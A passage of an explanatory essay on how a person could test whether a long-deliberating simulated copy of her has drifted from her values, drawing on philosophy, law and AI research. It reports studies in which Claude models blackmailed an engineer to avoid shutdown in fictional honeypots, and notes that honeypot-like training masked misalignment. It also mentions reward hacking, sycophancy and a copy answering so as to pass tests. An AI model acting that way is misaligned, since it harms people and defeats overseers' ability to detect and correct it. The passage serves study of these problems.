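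Ngo also describes the reverse process, *value concretization*, in which a broad value becomes a narrower one. In his example, an AI that values acquiring resources is trained further with money as the only resource, and ends up valuing only money. The two processes can work together. Once a copy has merged most of its values into one, it may treat the value left out as an untidy exception and drop it.

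A mind can't assume that making itself more consistent will leave its values otherwise unchanged. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven ways to train language models to give similar answers to related questions, using 108 models with known faults. The training generally reduced *reward hacking* (earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage) but made models more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. The training targeted consistency between answers, not between values, so it is only a rough parallel to what Ana's copy might do.

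Finally, a copy could keep all its values and change its mind about who counts. Ana's copy is a simulation, and it may reasonably come to think that a simulated person matters as much as one with a body. None of Ana's cases includes a simulated person, but some of the futures in the ranking contain trillions. The copy might then prefer a planet covered in computers to one covered in towns and forests. This change in view could be a correction, like its change of mind about fish, or drift. Ana's cases wouldn't reveal the change, so she wouldn't know to ask which it was.

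### Why the differences are largest at the extremes

Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) begins with the statistical fact that two measures can be closely correlated and still have different top scorers. For example, people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip.

Alexander applies this to happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Latin American countries lead when researchers ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask whether life is meaningful. Most comparisons don't depend on the measure. A millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain, and children learn the word "happy" from examples like these. One child may form a concept based mostly on how people rate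 their lives, and another may form one based mostly on their emotions. They could agree on 99.9 per cent of questions and discover the difference only if somebody asked them whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

In Alexander's account, moral views have a similar history. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all learned from the same everyday examples, so they agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. They disagree when someone takes each view to its extreme. Alexander caricatures the utilitarian's best universe as one filled with rats on heroin, and the believer's as one filled with giant cubes of semiprecious stone in which people sing hymns forever.

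Alexander then doubts that his statistical metaphor is strong enough. Somebody with the strongest arm still has a good grip, but the believer finds the drugged rats abominable rather than a close second to the hymns. He therefore compares moral views to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it makes no difference which train you take. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

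A ranking of all possible futures makes this worse, because whoever acts on it goes straight to the top. Suppose that a planner can raise welfare by *w* units, but only by reducing autonomy by *w*²/4 units, so each further gain is more expensive than the last. Ana wants the planner to stop when one more unit of welfare would cost one unit of autonomy. That happens at *w* = 2, where autonomy has fallen by 1 and her score is +1. The copy wants to go on until one more unit of welfare costs 19 units of autonomy, which happens at *w* = 38. Autonomy has then fallen by 361, and Ana's score is

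38 − 361 = −323

Ana would score changing nothing at 0 and the copy's favourite future far lower. Yet she and the copy agree that the planner should take the first two steps.

How much this matters depends on what Ana wants the copy for. Carlsmith argues that an AI's concepts only have to withstand the pressure that the AI will actually put on them. He also thinks people often have less at stake in borderline cases, because whatever makes a case borderline tends to make it less important. For example, someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive. If Ana consults the copy only about charities and hospitals, the low weight it gives autonomy may never do much harm. But managed contentment is a clear case of losing autonomy, and asking the copy to rank every possible future would put about as much pressure on its values as anything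 could.

Ana's own reactions may be less useful at the extremes. Alexander suspects that his moral sense follows the Red Line and the Green Line at once. Past the point where they separate, every destination repels him because it is far from one of the lines. If all extreme futures repel Ana too, her horror at the copy's favourite is weak evidence of drift, because she might be just as horrified by a faithful copy's favourite.

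One commenter on the essay suggests a cautious policy of scoring actions on a common scale under every value system that agrees on ordinary cases, then choosing the action whose lowest expected score is highest. The planner would then stop at *w* = 2, as long as Ana's actual values were among the systems considered, which somebody would have to ensure. The futures this policy recommended would not be terrible under any of these systems, but they might not be very good under any of them either.

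### Simplicity as a guide to new cases

People who hear about grue usually reply that "all emeralds are green" is the more natural hypothesis. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words such as "green" because they are better *entrenched*, meaning people have used them in many more past predictions. David Lewis thought the difference between plus and quus lies in the functions themselves. Adding 68 and 57 is going on in the same way as before, while computing quus means doing something different once the numbers get big. A delegate that cared about hunger until 31 December would also be doing something different after that date, so we can set it aside on either view.

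Philosophers have objected to Lewis's reply. Boghossian sees no obvious sense of "natural" that applies both to properties such as green and to mathematical functions. Another objection is that people seem to know what they mean by "plus" without first working out which hypothesis about themselves is simplest.

In Ana's case, the simplest values that fit the verdicts may not be hers. Caring only about welfare is simpler than caring about both welfare and autonomy. Welfare alone fits the first five verdicts in the welfare table, so a tester who saw only those and looked for the simplest values that fit would choose it. The preference for simplicity that rules out grue could therefore lead the tester to mistake Ana's values for something close to the copy's. The copy's own preference for simplicity could also have led it away from Ana's values.

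What counts as natural also depends on the learner. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 simple AI agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. The reward for reaching it fits several goals, including "go to crosses" and "go to red things". Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with pairs of objects they had never had to choose between in training.

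The agents' choices were systematic. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Agents usually went by shape more than by colour, as earlier research on this type of neural network would suggest. Agents trained on one object and then another tended to keep valuing features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

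Each agent extended its goal in an orderly way, but how it did so depended on its design and history as well as on the reward. Someone who expected the agent to follow colour would have been surprised, even after watching it find many red crosses. A copy of Ana at least starts with her brain, so what seems natural to her should seem natural to the copy, until a thousand years of different experiences change that. If the delegate exists only as a definition and an AI predicts its answers, the AI may extend Ana's verdicts in a way that would never occur to her.

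### Whether values have enough structure to predict

De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives a more hopeful reply in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He calls the difficulty of predicting all of a person's values from a limited sample the *value generalization problem*. People can obviously solve some of it. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from knowing that people care about their health and what scorpions do.

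In his view, our values look like a jumble because we usually list them without the connections between them. Many are *instrumental*, which means that we want one thing because it makes another more likely. A woman called Miriam values a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every outcome *x* that *o* affects

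Here r(*o*) is the value *o* has in itself. His formula for impact simplifies to

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*) − V(not *x*)] × [P(*x* given *o*) − P(*x* given not *o*)]

Suppose Miriam considers having flu 50 points worse than not having it, and the vaccine lowers her risk from 10 per cent to 4. The vaccine's impact is −50 × −0.06, or 3 points. Anyone who knows how she feels about flu and what she believes about vaccines can predict that she will want the vaccine, even if she has never had the chance to choose it. The same reasoning applies to catastrophes that have never happened, which nearly everyone wants to avoid because they would destroy so much that people already care about.

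This makes Ana's test more informative than a list of unrelated verdicts. If the copy had stopped caring about hunger, it would also care less about harvests, food prices and school canteens, except where they affected something else it valued. Its verdicts might therefore change on many cases, and Ana would need to find only one of them. She also doesn't need a separate case for every future, because if she and the copy have the same basic values and the same beliefs about the consequences, they will agree about futures that neither has considered.

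But de Font-Reaulx's formula needs the basic values as inputs, and Ana and her copy disagree about those values. They can hold identical beliefs about what managed contentment would do to people and still rank it differently, because they give different weights to welfare and autonomy. Their instrumental values may not reveal the difference. For example, both want adults to learn to read, because reading improves people's lives and gives them more control. De Font-Reaulx makes a related point about Miriam, who gets vaccinated. An AI that sees this and records only that she likes being vaccinated has missed her reason.

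Training an AI model on one value can also change its other values, in ways that are hard to predict from what the values mean. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained language models on 49 of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one at a time. They then measured how far each model moved towards or away from all 66 values in situations where values conflicted. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one affected the other, with a correlation of 0.05.

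Measurements of the models' internal activity while they applied the values to examples predicted the side effects much better, with a correlation of up to 0.45. So the side effects weren't random, but a person reading a list of the values would have had little chance of guessing them. The models were fairly small, and Liu and colleagues changed the models' values by training, not by argument. A copy of Ana might change in ways that make more sense to her, but she still shouldn't assume that changing one value would affect only those that seem related.

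### What happens when developers train models on cases

Language models have already behaved well on one set of cases and differently on others. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be in family medicine. An AI assistant might learn that the patient wants clear explanations, or only that the patient wants family doctors.

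Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether nine models would infer a user's moral value or a superficial preference that always went with it. In the examples, the user might always choose an option that avoided harm and was written formally over one that was just and written informally. The models then predicted the user's choice with the styles swapped, so that the option that avoided harm was informal and the just one was formal. They followed the moral value only 30 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would have given 50 per cent. Seeing 40 examples instead of a handful made almost no difference, as one would expect, since every example fitted both explanations. Telling the models to look for the underlying value raised the figure only to 33 per cent.

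These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may do better. Ashkinaze and colleagues also designed a worst case, since values and superficial preferences rarely go together perfectly in real life. Nothing in the examples showed that the moral value was the right explanation, so a model that followed the style wasn't making a logical error.

Anthropic found a more serious version of the problem in its own models, some of which had blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this out. It measured success with three *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, here by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average.

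They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the honeypots, and in every one an AI resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When they produced new responses in which the AI also discussed the ethics of what it was doing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1 per cent.

In another dataset, the user rather than the AI faced a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to achieve a reasonable goal, and the AI gave thoughtful advice in line with Anthropic's constitution. The table compares the results.

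| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Honeypot-like cases, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot-like cases, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more cases | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in difficult situations | 3 million | about 1% |

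The models in the last two rows did equally well on the honeypots. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on cases like the honeypots improved the honeypot results without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

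Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had the same weakness. It had trained on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on the honeypots.

The quality of the advice seems to have mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the honeypot rate was 19 per cent, little better than with no training. In separate experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. A large collection of this material lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was designed around blackmail.

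These results count against the most pessimistic reading of grue and quus. Training on one kind of case improved behaviour on very different ones, so models don't extend what they learn arbitrarily. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as the right answers. They don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they ran most experiments on mid-sized and small models. They also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

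*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found a similar contrast by examining models' internals. Training a model to speak as a particular character could make it fluent in the role while hardly changing what it internally treated as true. In *emergent misalignment*, where training on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely, the change extended well beyond the subject of the training. Two kinds of training that seemed to change a model's behaviour in similar ways could therefore have very different effects on what it did in other situations.

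Nobody has trained Ana's copy on her test cases, so its situation isn't quite the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But it has spent centuries fitting its theories to verdicts it remembers, and most of those verdicts are about the same kinds of situation as the test cases. Anthropic's researchers could tell their two best models apart because they had a second set of tests that didn't resemble the honeypots. If all of Ana's cases come from ordinary life, she has no such second set.

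## Choosing cases that would reveal a hidden change

Ana needs a second set of cases that doesn't resemble the first. Rather than draw more dilemmas at random from ordinary life, she can ask how her copy's values might have changed, then look for situations in which that change would alter a verdict. A *discriminating case* is a case on which a faithful delegate and a drifted one would give different verdicts. If the copy now cares a lot about welfare and hardly at all about autonomy, the future of managed contentment is a discriminating case, but the choice between reading lessons and fireworks isn't.

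A case that separates two sets of values can still be a bad test. Ana has never lived through anything like managed contentment, so her own verdict on it may be mistaken. People's verdicts are also less stable on harder cases. If she and the copy disagree about a case like that, either of them could easily be wrong.

### What a disagreement is worth

Take cases of one kind, each with two options. Let *d* be the share of them on which drift changes the delegate's verdict. Let *e* be the share on which Ana errs, which here means that she gives a verdict a faithful copy would reject. If her errors are unrelated to the drift, a faithful copy disagrees with her on a share *e* of the cases. A drifted copy disagrees when its verdict has changed and she is right, or when its verdict hasn't changed and she is wrong. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a disagreement is with a drifted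 copy than with a faithful one, is therefore

[*d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e*] / *e*

The table gives the ratio for four kinds of case, with invented values of *d* and *e*.

| Kind of case | Drift changes the verdict | Ana errs | Faithful copy disagrees | Drifted copy disagrees | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, chosen at random | 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Familiar, chosen to separate the values | 30% | 1% | 1% | 30.4% | 30 |
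| Harder, chosen to separate the values | 30% | 10% | 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| Very strange | 30% | 40% | 40% | 46% | 1.15 |

If Ana starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of drift, one disagreement on a familiar, well-chosen case raises it to about 97 per cent, while one on a very strange case raises it only to 53 per cent.

She also needs far fewer familiar cases than very strange ones. If she uses five familiar cases and fails any copy that disagrees with her even once, she will wrongly fail a faithful copy 5 per cent of the time and catch the drifted one 84 per cent of the time. She would need about 420 very strange cases to do roughly as well. Making those cases more sensitive to drift would hardly help, because even if drift reversed the copy's verdict on every one, the ratio would be only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

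So the best cases are those where the values Ana is worried about favor different verdicts, but she is still sure of her own. She can often find one by replacing a strange case with an everyday one that has the same conflict. Suppose an 80-year-old widower wants to stay in his own house. His daughter could trick him into signing the papers for a care home, where he would eat better and have more company. Ana is sure that the daughter shouldn't do it. A copy that gave autonomy almost no weight would probably approve, for much the same reason that it approves of managed contentment.

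### Changing one factor at a time

Writing several versions of a case that differ in a single factor can also make it more revealing. In the charity case, Ana's assistant could keep the telescope and change only the number of people who go hungry, from three hundred to one hundred, thirty and ten. Perhaps Ana chooses the food for thirty people but not for ten, while the copy chooses it for three hundred but not for one hundred. The original case would not have revealed this difference, because both choose the food when three hundred people go hungry.

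Philosophers use pairs like these to find out whether a factor matters morally. In 1975, James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One drowns him, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by while he dies. Neither man seems to behave worse, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't in itself matter morally, including in euthanasia.

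Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to arguments of this kind because they assume that a factor contributes the same amount whatever else is present. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives an example based on Kant, in which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Suppose we score a happy virtuous person at 10, an unhappy virtuous one at 4, a happy vicious one at −6 and an unhappy vicious one at −3. Happiness then adds 6 points if the person is virtuous and subtracts 3 if the person is vicious. Anyone who had studied only virtuous people would misjudge how happiness affects the score of a vicious person.

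Brown thinks Kagan should have blamed only a naive form of addition, in which the value of two facts together is always the sum of their separate values. That rule is absurd when applied to a fact and itself, because the fact would be worth twice its own value, which is possible only if it is worth nothing. Brown's corrected rule avoids counting shared content twice and is compatible with the Kantian view. But it no longer implies that happiness adds the same amount in both pairs, so it doesn't help us infer the amount in one pair from the amount in the other.

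Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a consideration can favour an act in one case and count against it, or not count at all, in another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016). The fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but sometimes a reason to keep quiet. Holists claim only that such shifts are possible, so some considerations may in fact always count the same way. McNaughton and Rawling have proposed limiting holism for this reason. Cold weather is usually a reason to wear a coat, though perhaps not for someone trying to impress hosts from Moscow. It is harder to think of a case in which inflicting undeserved harm counts in an act's favour.

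These objections do less damage to Ana's test than to Rachels's argument, which had to generalise from one pair of cases to all others. Ana and her copy judge the *same* cases, so if they switch to the telescope at different numbers, they disagree about those cases whether or not reasons add up. Her difficulty comes when they agree, because they might weigh hunger alike when a charity is spending money but differently when the hungry people are prisoners or when the choice concerns a whole civilisation. Likewise, they could agree about the widower and disagree about managed contentment.

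She can repeat each comparison against several backgrounds, but the number of cases grows quickly. With ten factors, each present or absent, she needs only 11 cases to change every factor once against a single background. Covering every combination would take 2^10, or 1,024. In practice she would have to pick a few backgrounds, preferably including some that share features with the futures she will have to decide about.

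Using several pairs also protects her from being misled by one. Hill points out in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* that Rachels's pair suggests killing is no worse than letting die, while other pairs that differ only in this factor suggest it is worse. Hill concludes that at least one of these intuitions is mistaken, and each side has an explanation for the other's error. A holist could reply that the factor matters in one setting and not in the other. On either view, a tester who used only one pair would have drawn the wrong general lesson.

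### Who chooses the factors

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a similar method to collect cases for guiding AI systems. In *Case Repositories*, they propose building a stock of cases with verdicts, which an AI could consult much as a judge consults earlier decisions. They tried the early steps on requests for legal advice, starting with 33 cases, many from Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks for a legal strategy.

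Feng and colleagues then held six workshops with 20 legal experts, who discussed which kinds of answer an AI could properly give and which features of a case affected their view. In the game company's case, these features included whether children played the games and what the advertisers did with data. A language model wrote new versions of the case by varying each feature. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it but keep it to themselves, and in a third they share it with the company. A setting called the step size controls how many versions the model writes and how finely they differ.

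In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful various answers would be, and can also edit the cases. Feng and colleagues warn that a case makes a weak precedent if people have no firm view about it or if it leaves out an important detail. Ana should drop such cases too, because she would learn little from a disagreement about them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares AI alignment with theories of how judges should decide, criticises the role of the experts because the cases vary only along dimensions that somebody already thought important. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued, and the hard part is knowing which of these matter. Caputo suggests that members of the public first deliberate about principles. A model would then write cases that test the limits of each principle,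 and people would say whether the principle applies.

Ana's own list of factors has the same weakness. She would think to vary hunger, promises and fairness, but perhaps not whether the people affected are simulated.

### Letting the copies find the cases

Ana may not have to guess the factor if the builders can run several copies of her. They could start ten copies from the same scan, give them different books and surroundings, and keep them from talking to each other. Each copy would judge 10,000 cases, far more than Ana could, and her assistant would send her only the cases on which the copies disagree.

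For example, suppose that one copy has stopped caring about hunger, the other nine haven't, and hunger decides one case in 200. The copies will disagree on about 50 of the 10,000 cases. A test of 100 random cases would probably miss the change. If she instead judges the 50 cases on which the copies disagree and reads them together, she will probably see that they are all about hunger, even if she never thought to test for it.

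Some of the cases that reach Ana will be poor tests, because copies are likely to disagree where two options are nearly equal, and that is also where Ana tends to change her own verdicts. She can judge each case twice, some days apart, and set aside those where her verdict changes.

A more serious weakness is that the method can't find drift that all the copies share, such as a change caused by never being hungry. The builders could let some copies go hungry from time to time, but they can vary only the influences they think of.

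They could also add an eleventh copy that hasn't deliberated at all. If the ten agree on the telescope and the fresh copy chooses the food, the case goes to Ana. She will also get every case where the ten have made the same correction, such as those about fish, so she will have to work out which changes are corrections and which are errors. The fresh copy can't reveal a fault in the scan. If the scanner failed to capture some part of Ana's sympathy, all eleven copies would lack it, and only the original Ana could notice.

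### Asking for reasons

A copy can also reach Ana's verdicts for reasons she would reject, as the two copies that spared Dev showed. So it makes sense for the copy to name the features of the case that decided its verdict, and for Ana to say whether they matter to her.

Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States have long worked in roughly this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away property that he holds for somebody else. A court rules that the recipient must return it because she received trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust, and she paid nothing. When the same three facts come up again, the court must either follow that decision or *distinguish* it by pointing to a difference that justifies another result. For example, the new recipient might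 have used the property as security for a loan, so that returning it would leave her worse off than before she received it.

When a court distinguishes a precedent, its new ruling must keep the facts the old one relied on and add to them, and it must still support the old result. Ana could hold her copy to the same two formal limits. Suppose the copy chooses the food in the original charity case but the telescope when the three hundred people are on hunger strike. It has kept the severe hunger, added the fact that these people have decided not to eat, and left the original verdict standing. Ana can now answer a much smaller question, whether their decision not to eat should change the verdict.

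The two limits don't exclude silly distinctions, because any two cases differ in some way. A copy could distinguish the second case because its hungry people live on an island. With enough exceptions like that, it could confine Ana's verdict to the single case she judged. The encyclopedia entry describes a stricter account, on which a court may distinguish a precedent only if doing so doesn't imply that the earlier court was wrong. The island distinction would fail this condition because living on an island gives no better reason to withhold food than the original case did. A copy that relied on it would be rejecting Ana's verdict.

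Reasons can also be too vague to predict the next verdict. In another of the entry's examples, a woman falls ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the manufacturer is liable. The rule behind that verdict might cover drinks, everything people consume, every article for human use, or anything that can injure someone if the maker is careless. If the copy chose the food "because those people were suffering", Ana should ask whether that reason applies only to people or also to animals or simulated minds.

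The main weakness is that the reasons a mind gives may not be the ones that led to its verdict. People in the rigged survey defended moral opinions they had never expressed, and judges may misdescribe their own reasoning in a subtler way. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh observes in *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* (serialised in The Volokh Conspiracy from an article first published in 2003) that judges are used to presenting their decisions as fully in line with precedent. They may therefore play down, even to themselves, how far they have widened a rule, and describe it as always having been that broad. A copy could similarly believe that it values autonomy for its own sake when only welfare now affects its verdicts.

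Ana can check a stated reason by changing the case so that nothing else could explain the verdict. If the copy objects to tricking the widower because the choice is his to make, she can add that he would never discover the trick and would be much happier in the care home. If the copy now approves, it was probably more concerned with his happiness than with his right to choose. If it still objects, that is some evidence for the reason it gave, though a copy with a motive to pass could see the purpose of the question and answer accordingly.

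### Testing along the way

The builders could save the copy's state every fifty years and test each of the 20 saved versions, instead of waiting for the thousand years to end. But comparing each version with the one before it can miss a large change that happens slowly.

Suppose that in every stage the copy reverses 2 per cent of the verdicts on which it still agrees with Ana, and never changes any of them back. Each version agrees with the previous one on at least 98 per cent of cases, so every check looks reassuring. Agreement with Ana falls to 90 per cent after five stages and 82 per cent after ten. After 20 stages it is

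0.98^20 = 0.67

or 67 per cent. Ana should therefore compare every version with her own original verdicts, which she recorded soon after the scan.

That comparison also becomes easier as the changes add up. If Ana departs from her settled view on one verdict in ten, she would need about 2,300 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the change after one stage, while keeping the chance of failing a faithful copy at 5 per cent. After 20 stages, she would need 14.

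One such series of small steps comes from the law. In 1852, New York's highest court decided *Thomas v. Winchester*, in which a wholesaler had sold a mislabeled bottle of poison. Columbia Magazine's *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law* recounts that the bottle passed through a druggist and a retailer before it reached a patient, who had no contract with the wholesaler. The court held the wholesaler responsible anyway. In a 1916 opinion for the New York Court of Appeals, Judge Benjamin Cardozo traced how later courts had applied the idea, first to a contractor whose badly built scaffold injured a painter's workers, and then to the maker of a coffee urn that exploded in a restaurant.

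In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), a Buick's defective wheel had collapsed and injured the driver, who had bought the car from a dealer. Cardozo wrote that the principle was "not limited to poisons, explosives, and things of like nature", and the court held Buick liable. The rule now covered anything reasonably certain to endanger people if made carelessly.

Volokh explains why a rule may move a long way like this without anyone stopping it. Observers tend to defer to a judge who goes only slightly beyond precedent and to scrutinize only the decisions that stand out. A rule can therefore move from A to B to C to D although no one in charge would have moved it from A to D directly. *Precedent Slippery Slopes* (2023) notes that several legal writers consider such slippery-slope arguments valid, or even strong, where courts have to follow precedent. Many other people treat them as fallacies.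 A copy that treats each century's conclusions as settled when it begins the next is in a similar position to a court that has to follow precedent.

Many small changes can also add up to an improvement. A carelessly made wheel can injure a driver as surely as mislabelled poison can injure a patient, so extending the New York rule from poison to wheels looks more like a correction than like drift. Similarly, we can't tell from 67 per cent agreement whether Ana's copy has drifted or has made many corrections.

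The saved versions can help her find out. If the final copy rejects one of her verdicts and changed its mind only once, she can find the fifty-year stage in which that happened by testing at most five saved versions. She first asks the version halfway through, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. She can then look at what the copy read or experienced during that stage. If it changed its verdict on fish farms soon after studying the nervous systems of fish, for example, that suggests a correction.

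### Proving that no step goes wrong

It would be better still to show in advance that no stage can introduce drift. In an older online discussion of Christiano's schemes for building AI out of simulated human judgment, one contributor sketched how such a proof might work. Many short-lived simulations of a person would share the thinking, each spending an hour on one question or on splitting it into smaller ones. The argument resembles mathematical induction, in which one proves something for a first case and then shows that it carries over from each case to the next:

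1. Questions that arrive naturally from the outside world are very unlikely to change the person's values significantly within an hour.
2. A person whose values are intact won't deliberately turn a harmless question into a harmful one.
3. Running each step many times with small random differences, and taking a vote, removes harmful questions that arise by accident.
4. So none of the questions is harmful, and no simulation's values drift.

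The contributor called the argument sloppy but thought somebody might be able to strengthen it. The argument seems most convincing for problems such as positions in the board game Go, which are unlikely to change anybody's values.

A sceptic raised three objections. First, someone with a model of the person and fairly crude search methods might be able to write a single page that corrupted the person's values. Second, the simulations have to pass information to one another, so one of them could spread a mistaken philosophical revelation to the others. Voting removes accidents, but it doesn't help if the person tends towards certain bad arguments, or if the strange surroundings encourage them. Third, the system's answers go out into the world and influence the questions that come back, so later questions no longer arrive naturally. Somebody could use a series of innocent-looking questions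 to work out how to write a harmful one. The contributor found this last objection especially interesting and thought it might be the biggest problem for an argument of this form.

The proof would also need each step to be extremely safe. A thousand years contains nearly nine million hours. If each hour's simulation had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted, and voting caught none of these failures, about nine simulations would go wrong.

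The sceptic thought the difficulty was more fundamental for ethical questions. A mind that thinks about values will meet philosophical arguments, and without a good theory of correct philosophical reasoning, nobody can prove that it will handle them correctly. Such a theory might be a set of instructions for people or a formal method for a machine, but the sceptic doubted that anyone would produce either.
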